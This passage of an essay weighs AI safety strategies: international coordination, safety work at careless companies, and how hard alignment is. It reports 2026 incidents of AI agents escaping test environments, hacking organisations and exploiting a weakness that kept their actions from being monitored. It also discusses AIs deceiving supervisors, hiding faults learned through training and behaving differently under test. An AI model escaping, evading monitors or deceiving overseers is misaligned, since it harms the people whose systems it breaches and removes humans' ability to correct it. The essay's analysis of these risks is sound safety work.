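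Soares thinks there are far fewer. He expects the alignment research, honestly assessed, to show that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he expects people to press on regardless. He hopes for a switch to Plan S, which would require humanity to be especially competent and lucky and to heed the warning signs, but he thinks a shutdown "has a shot". So he calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and says attempting it "doesn't look completely fatal".

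Someone with his view can still favour coordination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plan A works as written 5% of the time and another 25% of the time leads to a shutdown, which succeeds in half of those cases. The chance of survival under Plan A is then 17.5%. If the chance in a race is 2%, each percentage point of probability moved from racing to Plan A raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.16 points. That is about a third of the gain on Lifland's figures, but it may still be the best use of a year for someone who expects almost every other kind of work to fail.

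The team behind Plan A also takes Plan S seriously, and one member wrote on LessWrong that it "might even be better than Plan A". The team's main objection is that a shutdown would probably collapse within a decade or so, and researchers would have learned less about alignment by then because they would have had no new models to study. Another commenter there proposed destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that the world would be 10–20 years from any new race if the deal broke down. A Plan A team member replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be a bigger threat if nobody else had many.

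Neither side can settle this disagreement without knowing how long a deal between the United States and China would last. The disagreement matters less for the engineer, because under either plan governments would need to find chips and check how people use them.

### Whether the governments would agree

Many critics say that America or China would never agree to such a deal. Alexander thinks China has good reasons to agree. Its leaders would share many of the American worries about social disruption and loss of control, and they are currently losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement for them. This also makes the deal harder to sell in Washington, because America would be giving up its lead.

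Yishan, a critic whom Mowshowitz discusses, believes that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but would never sign a deal that kept America ahead. Mowshowitz replies that if so, there may be no terms that both countries could accept, because even a wise American government would want a lot in return for equality. He still thinks a deal is possible, since both sides would gain so much from it and many agreements have looked impossible until they were signed.

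Kokotajlo's favourite precedent is the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two had been close to enemies and still mistrusted each other, but their staffs were in constant contact as they planned the war together, and he expects Plan A to work similarly. He also points out that a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on their owner, whereas he thinks AI, under current conditions, more likely than not would. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to slow down, but the US government may not believe it.

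Bayesian Investor looks instead to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. It failed, but he thinks it wasn't hopelessly far from working, and that the case against an AI deal now is no stronger than the case against a nuclear deal was then. He admits he is worried by how long a real nuclear agreement took. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 22 years later, in 1968, and a delay like that would be far too long if superintelligence is due around 2030. He expects limits on robots to be the hardest part to negotiate, because a cap per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while a cap based on current numbers would preserve it.

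China's agreement may not be necessary at first. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for American regulation, which Hamamoto summarises. One would require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70%, to serve outside customers, leaving less for building the next model. Another would bar them from using any model to automate AI research until nine months after it finished training. Chinese developers learn much from American models and leaked methods, so slower American progress should slow them too. This avoids the objection that China would never agree, but by Lifland's figures domestic regulation gives only a 45% chance of avoiding a takeover.

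### Too many unlikely steps

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, says he first thought Plan A was unrealistic because too many improbable things had to go right. He then decided that needing so many improbable things meant the problem was very hard and Plan A was the best plan available.

Both can be true, and the odds should reflect both. Suppose a deal needs five independent steps, each with a 60% chance: a scare that worries voters, a willing American president, a willing Chinese leader, working verification and enough support to survive the first year. The chance of all five is about 8%, which is within the paper's range. These numbers are only an illustration, and the steps wouldn't be independent. A big enough scare would make most of the others more likely, so the true chance could be a good deal higher than 8%.

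The full story is much less likely than that, because it also includes specific dates, growth rates and data centres in Mongolia, but few of those details have to come true. Mowshowitz quotes Greenblatt's claim that the plan is fairly robust to partial or badly executed versions, because verification and strong transparency "suffices to go pretty far" and a poor version can develop into a better one. If so, the relevant probability is that of any broadly similar outcome, and the engineer's devices would be useful in most of those outcomes.

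Not all partial versions help, though. A deal that let the chips accumulate without the kill switches would have the worst form of Davidson's problem. Politicians could also easily turn Plan B into sabotage without a slowdown, as its own authors warn. Greenblatt's claim is more convincing for a version that keeps the inspections and drops the more exotic parts.

### Political will in 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. He found this very encouraging because until recently the companies had basically been describing Plan D.

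On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed outside evaluators at each company, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise limits how fast a company may develop AI. Such a limit depends on the other two proposals, which no company can carry out alone.

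The American government has moved less. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The auditors could help a later government check compliance with stricter requirements, but the accord doesn't slow anyone down. A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*).

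The agreement with China is the closest thing so far to the start of Plan A. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. As of early October, that exchange had not taken place, and neither government had committed to limits or inspections. Regular contact between officials resembles the wartime coordination that Kokotajlo admires, but two countries might also want a channel for reporting accidents while they race.

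Trump's refusal matters less if the scenario's dates are right, because in it a new president makes the deal in 2029. But Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, before Trump leaves office. If Kokotajlo is right, there is about an even chance that a president who has ruled out slowing down will make the most important decisions. Bayesian Investor warns against reading too much into current positions, because opinions are shifting so fast that they are a poor guide to next year's. The 2026 evidence gives some support to the authors' odds of 3–20%, but a much higher figure would be hard to justify from a letter, an essay and a dialogue that hasn't yet produced any limits.

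### What a year of work now would add

A well-coordinated world would have plenty of money and talent, which weakens the case for preparing for it now. If Plan A really brought a million researcher-years of safety work, one more researcher-year of alignment research in 2026 would be a millionth of the total, compared with half a per cent in Plan D, which would have 200 researcher-years. During a slowdown, people with better tools would probably repeat much of the research that people do now to prepare for it.

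The objection is weaker for work that has to be done before a deal can be reached. Alexander says that the verification technology would take one or two years to get ready, and he has recommended grants to organisations developing it. If a crisis made both governments want inspections, they couldn't make up for that lost time by hiring more engineers. On Lifland's estimates, a race takes only about a year to go from automated coding to AI that could take over, so a delay of even a few months in reaching a deal could be decisive.

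But the engineer shouldn't credit herself with the whole value of a deal. Other people are building similar devices, and the scenario begins with crude measures such as public lists of chip purchases and visits by inspectors. Her year of work might bring good verification somewhat sooner, or lead politicians to take a deal more seriously because they can see that it's feasible. That might still be a large effect for one person, but nobody has measured it.

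People without hardware skills can prepare a policy instead. Alexander borrows the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens in crises and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. A LessWrong commenter who thinks Plan A is too weak similarly argues for preparing now for a sudden surge of political will, though he considers such a surge unlikely.

MIRI has reorganised itself around this kind of reasoning. It spent most of the 2010s on technical alignment research, and in 2020 Soares wrote that its latest research programme had largely failed. In 2023 it made its main aim an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its second priority was communications in support of that aim, and it continued research at a lower priority. Where governments weren't ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical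 capacity to stop dangerous projects later.

MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. It had gained some hope in politics, because the public and officials took warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's website for a week, and the leader of the US Senate opened a forum by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but chose it because everything else it knew of looked even less likely to succeed.

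One dissenter there argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength, and expected persuading scientists and decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years. Almost three years later, the American government has made no binding commitment to slow AI down, and the strongest public calls for one in 2026 have come from inside the companies.

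## The case for preparing for poorly governed worlds

Someone who expects no treaty can still think safety work is worth doing. Companies may well build very powerful AI under weak rules, especially if it comes soon, and few safety plans are designed for a careless developer. If precautions that take little money or effort could still prevent some disasters at such a company, a year spent preparing for that situation might prevent more harm than a year spent preparing for a treaty that probably won't happen. This argument holds even if the race to build powerful AI is very dangerous, as long as its outcome isn't already certain.

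### How much a company might care

Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, describes four levels of political will that an AI developer might have. He works at Redwood Research, a group that looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they have the wrong goals. His four regimes are:

- The "safety case" regime: the developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if they try hard to get past its precautions.
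- The "rushed reasonable developer": the company would like to be careful but is in too much of a hurry to do it well.
- The "rushed unreasonable developer": the company is bad at safety measures and won't put much effort into them.
- The "existential war" regime: the developer is fighting an enemy and considers defeat as bad as an AI takeover, so it accepts much larger risks.

Shlegeris thinks competition will probably keep companies out of the first regime, and little has happened in 2026 to suggest otherwise. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). His 1% target measures something different, but a company that met it would probably have far fewer such incidents.

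### Why careless companies are likely

A treaty looks unlikely, given the 5–20% odds that 80,000 Hours reports, but companies could be careful even without one. Shlegeris therefore needs another reason to expect carelessness, and he suggests two ways it could happen. A single company might be clearly ahead and also irresponsible, which he finds quite plausible. Or several companies might have powerful AI at the same time, in which case he thinks it very likely that at least some would be careless.

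Simple arithmetic supports the second possibility. Suppose five companies have powerful AI and each has a 30% chance of being careless. If those chances were independent, there would be an 83% chance that at least one company was careless. The figure would be lower if the same pressures made the companies careless or careful together, but care at four companies still wouldn't make the fifth one safe.

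When time is short, carelessness is more likely because governments and company leaders have less chance to change course. Even people at companies with large safety teams plan around this pressure. In 2025, a researcher writing on Anthropic's alignment blog argued that, because of weak regulation and strong competition, developers couldn't count on having the years they would need to understand AI systems deeply. The researcher expected developers to "muddle through" and still thought a good outcome likely.

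Shlegeris worries that safety researchers plan too much for a responsible developer with a substantial lead. Some of the best-known plans fit that description. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* is written for an imaginary company, Magma, whose sole objective is to minimise the risk of a takeover by AIs or by people. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company under Plan C, where the United States spends its lead on safety. A careless company could still borrow parts of either plan, and two documents don't prove that the whole field has this gap. Still, one commenter on Shlegeris's essay gives a believable reason for it. He had argued for years that AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2028, and he thinks people neglect that possibility because it is hard to plan for.

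### Ten worried employees

Shlegeris then imagines a careless company where about ten employees are very worried that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. Their colleagues sometimes talk about AI risk but don't take this danger seriously. As in many start-ups, people mostly decide how to do the jobs they take on, so the ten have some freedom. But they have little political capital and keep their jobs only while firing them would be more trouble than putting up with them.

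Their precautions therefore have to use few resources and be easy for everyone else to live with, because the company will drop any that slow colleagues down. Within those limits, the ten can collect evidence of danger to win more support, make it harder for the company's AIs to escape, or try to build a model that people could trust with later alignment work. Shlegeris believes they could substantially reduce the risk from their company, though he gives no figure. In a race of about a year, ten people would do 5% of the 200 researcher-years of safety work that Lifland expects under Plan D.

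Shlegeris also expects the ten to have help from outside the company, where there would be many more worried people than inside. If the careless company leads, he suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader could adopt over making their own AI safer. If several companies are tied, the ten should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and let people elsewhere do the research that helps everyone. So the engineer could prepare for this scenario without joining a careless company, by developing low-budget precautions before anyone needs them.

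A small example of outside help came in October 2026, when The Straits Times reported that Redwood Research and METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had found several new weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes. The review is good evidence that outsiders can find problems a company has missed. It is weaker evidence that they could do so at a careless company, which might never let them in. One of Shlegeris's commenters adds that such a company might stop its own staff from publishing evidence of risk.

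### Whether anyone would listen to them

Several commenters think Shlegeris greatly overrates what the ten could do. One, drawing on experience at Google, says there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make somebody's work harder. In a big company, he points out, even finding out what another team is doing usually means bothering its members. Another commenter says things could get worse if the company stopped hiring people who worry about misalignment, or used AI to do most of the work and left the most important project to a small, trusted group.

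One reply is that Google's production systems are more complicated than most and that the ten would work mainly on AI the company uses internally. Another commenter suggests precautions that also improve the product, since colleagues would have less reason to resist them.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the sceptics are right about how much cooperation is needed. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) how the company made it harder to trick its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Staff had to change production systems, deal with customers' complaints, judge requests for exemptions and work with other firms that offered the models. Karnofsky believes the company wouldn't have managed this without something very like its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public document that made the work an official goal with the leadership's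 support. The ten employees in the scenario would have no such document to cite.

The argument about computing power matters less. Shlegeris imagines the ten having 3% of the company's total. Their share by headcount would be 1%, since such a company might have about 1,000 researchers. The person who persuaded Shlegeris to use the higher figure replied that the team could get more than that because some of its projects, such as monitoring how staff use the AI, would be easy to justify on other grounds. The commenter with experience at Google would lower the figure to about 0.3%, because the company would see the team's work as less useful than other research. But he thinks 0.3% is enough for useful safety work, so he and Shlegeris disagree mainly about whether colleagues would cooperate.

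Who the ten are also matters. The same critic expects ten randomly chosen safety researchers to achieve little, and his opponents agree that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. A brilliant engineer who hates office politics might do more good outside.

Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff. He doesn't extend this advice to Anthropic, where so many people already work on safety that one more adds much less. Some commenters reply that people who left other companies saw no workable way to do the job there. Those people knew their employers well, so their departures are some evidence against his advice. He says, however, that many of them left mainly because they found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere.

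### Surviving without dignity

In 2023, Karnofsky made the best-known case for hope about badly run worlds, using the phrase "success without dignity". He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%, even assuming that the field working on misaligned AI would hardly grow and would make no surprising discoveries. He argued that a takeover is a fairly specific event, and that people who are nearly certain of it should have to prove their case.

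He thinks people first need to build safe AI of roughly human level, which could be anything from trivial to extremely hard. Then they have to stop others from building dangerous AI. If large numbers of safe AIs existed by then, they might find a cheap alignment method that every developer could use. They might also persuade governments to impose strict standards by clearly demonstrating the danger, or make computer systems secure enough to contain even very capable AIs, and any one of these three might be enough.

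Karnofsky believes most successful human efforts, including the eradication of smallpox, look terrible from close up. Badly flawed efforts can still protect people. But the smallpox campaign is an imperfect comparison, because health workers could fail in one place and try again, while nobody could try again after an AI takeover.

He considers three arguments for despair. AI might become too powerful for its supervisors too quickly, human-level AI might be hard to build without dangerous ambitions, and attackers might win even if safe AIs greatly outnumbered them. He thinks each argument is less than 50% likely to be right. If each had a 40% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be about 22%. So a person could accept most of his reasoning and still expect to lose, but a 22% chance would leave plenty of room for extra work to help.

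Later events have weakened one of Karnofsky's reasons for hope. In 2023, the leading models learned mainly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results. Karnofsky liked that balance because reinforcement learning can reward an AI for deceiving its supervisors, but he guessed that the share of reinforcement learning would grow. By September 2026, OpenAI relied on it enough that suspending it was a large part of the company's pause in training.

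The evidence on computer security is mixed. OpenAI tested its defences with teams of agents, which found unknown flaws that the company then fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) reported that the agents also escaped from closed environments and reached the live internet during the tests. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Its developers had fixed the underlying fault in February without realising it was a security problem, and they didn't release a new version at the time. AI can find a weakness quickly, but users stay exposed until they receive the fix.

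His assumption that the field would hardly grow now looks too pessimistic. In late 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

### What the companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop developing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. The old policy had made an exception for cases where rivals pressed ahead. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, argued that rivals close behind would treat a pause by one company as an opportunity. He also thought the old rule put pressure on staff to conclude that a model wasn't dangerous, because admitting that it was could have forced the company to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports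 that the company also argued it would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind.

Not everyone accepted this. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Yudkowsky as writing that he would "probably feel pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, a commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had described the policy to him as an explicit commitment. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but he accepts that it was easy to read as a binding promise to pause even if other companies didn't, and says Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A promise to pause lasted less than three years at a company with an unusually large safety staff.

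AI agents then carried out a series of intrusions. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after a model escaped. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the pause lasted two weeks for one kind of training. After its models broke into three organisations during tests, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

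In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models, for 11 days according to the Tribune. OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026).

These companies were reacting to trouble they had already had. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed again, postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that no incident had prompted the decision this time and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. UA.News adds that smaller research projects continued, and that Amodei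 was prepared to extend the delay if security hadn't improved enough by January.

Nine months earlier, Karnofsky had doubted that a policy like the old one would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. Anthropic has now accepted a delay that Amodei calls "very substantial", though no pledge required it. This is some evidence that companies can be willing to slow down without binding promises, although Amodei still calls a general pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

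By Lifland's estimates, a six-week delay could matter a lot, even though AI could be dangerous for years. He estimates that Plan C would take only about five weeks longer than Plan D to reach AI that could take over, yet he gives Plan C a 40% chance of avoiding a takeover, compared with 25% for Plan D. These estimates apply to a delay at the most dangerous stage, when developers can study the systems that matter most. A delay in 2026 is probably worth less, especially if only one company accepts it. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a few such delays could also give the lead to a less careful rival.

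Other companies have had similar incidents without announcing comparable delays. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies in May, and KTVU reports that Google disclosed this only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Late disclosure doesn't prove that Google ignores misalignment, but we can't infer much about how every rival will act from the care OpenAI and Anthropic have taken. Those two now look closer to Shlegeris's rushed reasonable developer than to his careless one, which makes his scenario of several evenly matched developers, one of them careless, more relevant than when he wrote it.

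### How low survival would have to be

The main objection is that these worlds are lost whatever a few people do. Whether that is right depends on the default chance of survival. As an illustration, suppose that precautions that take few resources, adopted with the help of insiders and outsiders, would double the odds of survival in a full race, which is probably generous. Suppose also that the chance of such a race is 40%, within the 25–50% range that *Plan A* gives for Plan D.

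The table compares this with doubling the odds of a deal like Plan A, which raises its probability from 10% to about 18%. It assumes that the extra probability comes from the race and that the chance of survival under the deal is 72%, Lifland's figure for avoiding a takeover. Gains are in percentage points of the total chance of survival.

| Default survival chance in the race | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain from safety work in the race | Gain from a likelier deal |
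|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (Greenblatt) | 71% | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| 25% (Lifland) | 40% | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 10% (Kokotajlo) | 18% | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| 2% | 3.9% | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.04 | 5.9 |

If the objection means that nothing a few people do could matter, it holds only when the default chance of survival is well below 1%. At 2%, the success curve is about twelve times flatter than at 40%, but the gain in the table is still 0.8 points, which is a large effect for a small group to have.

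If the objection means that the same effort would do more good elsewhere, it is correct when the default chance of survival is below about 16%. That threshold was about 8% in the earlier two-world example because the uncoordinated world there had a 90% chance of happening instead of 40%. It would fall from 16% to about 5% if doubling the odds of a deal took three times as much effort as doubling the odds of survival in the race. At Kokotajlo's 10%, work on the deal does more good if both take equal effort, but safety work in the race does more good if the deal is three times as hard to influence. At Lifland's 25% and Greenblatt's 55%, safety work in the race does more good in both cases.

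But if Lifland's 25% consisted entirely of futures in which alignment was so easy that even a careless company would survive, the ten employees would not save anyone.

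## The case that most worlds are already won or lost

The ten employees also change nothing if alignment is so hard that a careful company with ten years to spare would still fail. Both limits apply to almost any safety work, so it can change the outcome only if alignment is too hard for a careless developer but possible for a careful one. Someone who thinks few worlds are like that will conclude that most are already won or lost.

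Unlike government coordination, the difficulty of alignment isn't something anyone can choose. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of difficulty with the steam engine near the easy end, the Apollo moon programme further along, and near the hard end P versus NP, a problem in theoretical computer science that has been unsolved for more than fifty years. An Anthropic researcher uses this scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from late 2025. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, the researcher thinks the problem is about as hard as the steam engine and they will probably solve it. But the researcher argues that the difficulty could still be comparable to Apollo's, and might even come close to that of P versus NP.

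### Survival by difficulty and coordination

The table combines difficulty with coordination. All its figures are invented for illustration. The last two columns give the gain, in percentage points, from technical work that doubles the odds of survival.

| Alignment is | Survival with coordination | Survival without it | Gain from coordination | Gain from technical work, no coordination | Gain from technical work, with coordination |
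|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 95% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Middling | 85% | 35% | 50 | 16.9 | 6.9 |
| Hard | 30% | 1% | 29 | 1.0 | 16.2 |

In the easy world, nothing anyone does makes much difference, as the argument claims. Whether the hard world is already lost depends on who is acting. A safety researcher at a racing company could fairly call it lost, since doubling the odds there gains only one point, but a diplomat couldn't, because a slowdown gains 29 points.

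Government coordination also makes technical work about sixteen times more valuable in the hard world, but less valuable in the middling world, where coordination has already removed most of the danger. So a researcher who expects alignment to be hard has more reason to want a treaty than one who expects it to be middling, even if both plan to spend their careers on technical work.

The 30% in the hard world could come from researchers who use the extra years to solve alignment, or governments that learn how hard it is and switch to a full shutdown, as Soares hopes. If alignment were impossible, only the shutdown could save anyone.

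If the three levels of difficulty are equally likely, coordination raises the chance of survival from about 44% to 71%. More than a third of that gain comes from the hard world, so anyone who dismissed that world as hopeless would badly undervalue a treaty.

### Working where trial and error fails

One use of this reasoning is to ignore the worlds that will survive anyway. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. John Wentworth (2022), an alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that humanity probably survives if this method works for alignment. He concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should work mostly on worlds where it fails.

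Trial and error could fail if AI suddenly becomes far more capable, so that the first design has to be right, or if an AI behaves well to deceive its makers. Wentworth is at least as interested in more ordinary failures. He imagines a software manager who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on his screen. The programmers stop the software from reporting its errors, so the manager's screen looks better but customers have the same trouble as before. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers and developers train it to earn higher ratings, similarly fixes some faults and teaches the AI to hide others.

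Sometimes people don't know what to look for. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The generator works perfectly, and the plans spread around the world before anyone asks whether it could be turned into a bomb. Harm can also be too slow for a test to reveal. A short laboratory trial would not have exposed the damage that leaded petrol did to brains over decades.

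Wentworth is right that effort adds little where survival is already likely. But a high chance of failure isn't enough to make a world worth working on. In the table, technical work helps less in the uncoordinated hard world than in the easy one, although the hard world is far more dangerous. A world where trial and error fails is worth working on only if some other method has a reasonable chance of succeeding there.

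He may also worry too little about the worlds he leaves out. Trial and error protects a company only if its staff look for faults and take the time to fix them. The Anthropic researcher expects developers to solve a steam-engine problem but admits they could still fail, which would be "particularly embarrassing". Low-budget precautions at a careless company might prevent that kind of failure.

Wentworth favours theory over trial and error, arguing that engineering usually works well only where people already understand the theory. His plan, barely changed in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is to understand how minds form abstract concepts, use that understanding to find a good goal among an AI's own concepts, and point the AI at it. If time is short he would give some of the work to AI, but he expects progress to depend on humans who understand enough to tell real results from worthless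 ones. One reader objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human mind, so an AI might not contain them in a usable form. The reader also thought Wentworth's progress looked slow for the time he expects to have.

Another critic, who has proposed a way to train AIs to accept correction, replied to Wentworth in October 2025 with *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*. The critic imagines an AI equivalent to a thousand fast, very clever people, controlled by an extremely cautious team that faces no political pressure and no race. Even then, the critic estimates a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability causes disaster, a 50% chance that deception does, and a 70% chance that confusion about what to aim for does. If these risks are independent, the team has about an 11% chance of success.

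Both expect failure, but only Wentworth is sure of it. On the logistic curve, the same effort raises the chance of success about ten times as much starting from 11% as from 1%, so whether a cautious team should bother with trial and error could depend on who is right.

They disagree mainly about what an AI's makers can learn from its behaviour. Wentworth says training can reward an AI for sounding as though it searches its own mind for hidden plans, and that pretending may be easier than really searching. The critic compares the problem to teaching algebra, where a teacher can learn something about whether a pupil understands by setting harder questions, leaving the room and asking for essays. Wentworth thinks that in practice people misjudge how what they can measure relates to what they care about, and that they would often do better to ignore the measurement.

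He seems to go too far. Tests have exposed bad habits in many AIs, and developers have used the results to fix them. But passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one, especially if the AI can tell it is being tested.

### Preparing for each level of difficulty

Anthropic takes a broader approach than Wentworth. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the future into three scenarios by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe:

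- In optimistic scenarios, existing methods are already largely good enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption.
- In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In pessimistic scenarios, the problem is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI.

The company expected safety research to matter most in intermediate scenarios. In an optimistic scenario, it said, its own choices would matter much less, and it might turn to helping policymakers with AI's social effects. In a pessimistic one, it would collect evidence that safety methods can't work and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

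This plan treats a world where alignment is hard as still winnable. The same experiments might produce a working method if alignment is moderately difficult, or convincing evidence of failure if it's hard. In the table, evidence that persuaded governments to coordinate would be worth 29 points in the hard world, far more than the technical work.

Anthropic also named the plan's main weakness, which is that a pessimistic scenario could look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. The signs might be sudden and hard to spot, so the company promised to act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. That promise would be hard to keep for a business whose income depends on building more capable models, because its staff would have to recognise the signs in time and then argue against their own products.

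Three years later, people at the company disagree about how hard the problem is. Jan Leike (2026), who works on alignment there, says in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. The 2025 essay argues that there are still strong reasons to take the hard scenarios seriously. Amodei's decision to delay one model while opposing a general pause fits an intermediate scenario much better than a pessimistic one.

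### Refusing to assume that alignment is easy

Some people respond to a hard problem by acting as if it were easy, because they think everyone is doomed otherwise. Tamsin Leake rejects this in the LessWrong post *continue working on hard alignment don't give up*. Leake would compare the hard and easy cases by multiplying the probability of each by the value achievable in it. Leake thinks the hard case has the higher product, because alignment is probably hard enough and Leake's plan for it seems workable enough.

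The method is sound, but the answer depends heavily on how good the plan is. If we use the table's technical gains for uncoordinated worlds and leave out the middling case, work suited to the hard world is the better choice only if the chance that alignment is hard is above about 71%. If Leake's plan would gain three points in that world instead of one, the threshold falls to about 45%. Most researchers think well of their own plans, so they should ask for outside opinions when the threshold is this sensitive to a plan's quality.

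Several readers disputed the other part of the calculation. One said that the hard version of the problem rested on mistaken models of the world and looked "more false by the day". He put much of his hope in a method that uses human feedback from the start of training. Another replied that the real danger would come later, when developers used reinforcement learning to turn AI models into agents that pursue goals. Developers have since used reinforcement learning extensively for this purpose, with mixed results.

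In undated comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leake adds that the difficulty of alignment is a logical fact. It is the same in every future, even though some futures may have a treaty and others may not, so there is no separate group of easy worlds to save. The probabilities in the sum reflect only people's uncertainty.

The expected-value calculation stays the same, but the engineer can no longer raise the total chance of survival by making a better world more likely. She can make a coordinated world more likely by building inspection devices, but she can't make an easy world more likely if alignment is in fact hard.

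A partial exception is that developers choose what kind of AI to build, and some kinds may be easier to align. Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* gives the example of training an AI to write the code a particular person would write, instead of whatever code best achieves a goal, which leaves less room for dangerous ambitions. Karnofsky expects AIs without such limits to eventually be more powerful, so a company in a race would be tempted to drop the limits.

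### Whether anyone can know that a world is lost

A fatalist might accept all this and still say that the outcome is settled, even if nobody knows which way. To see how much of the probability would have to be settled, we can assume that solving alignment takes between ten and a billion researcher-years, with each tenfold step equally likely. For the supply, we can use Lifland's figures of 200 researcher-years in a race and a million in a slowdown. The range is invented, and the calculation treats all researcher-years as equally useful.

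On those assumptions, there is a 16% chance that the race alone would be enough, a 38% chance that even the slowdown wouldn't be, and a 46% chance that the slowdown succeeds where the race fails. To reduce that last share to almost nothing, the fatalist would have to know that the work needed doesn't fall between 200 and a million researcher-years, and it's hard to see what evidence could establish that.

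The fatalist has a better case against small efforts. Ten more people working through a year-long race would raise the supply from 200 to 210 researcher-years. That would increase the chance of success by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so more than 99 times in 100 the ten would make no difference. But a quarter-point increase in humanity's chance of survival is an enormous benefit from ten researcher-years of work, so a small group can have excellent reasons to try even if it can't change the outcome in most worlds.

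Greenblatt makes a similar claim without the arithmetic, writing that risk is "very elastic to how much people try" (quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*).

Karnofsky doubts anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He describes several deep problems with testing an AI that may be trying to look safe, and several hopes for getting around them. One is that researchers will learn to read an AI's internal workings well enough to tell whether it is deceiving them. He gave that roughly even odds if transformative AI was less than a decade away. He thought most of his hopes were much more likely to work out if AI projects moved cautiously than if they raced.

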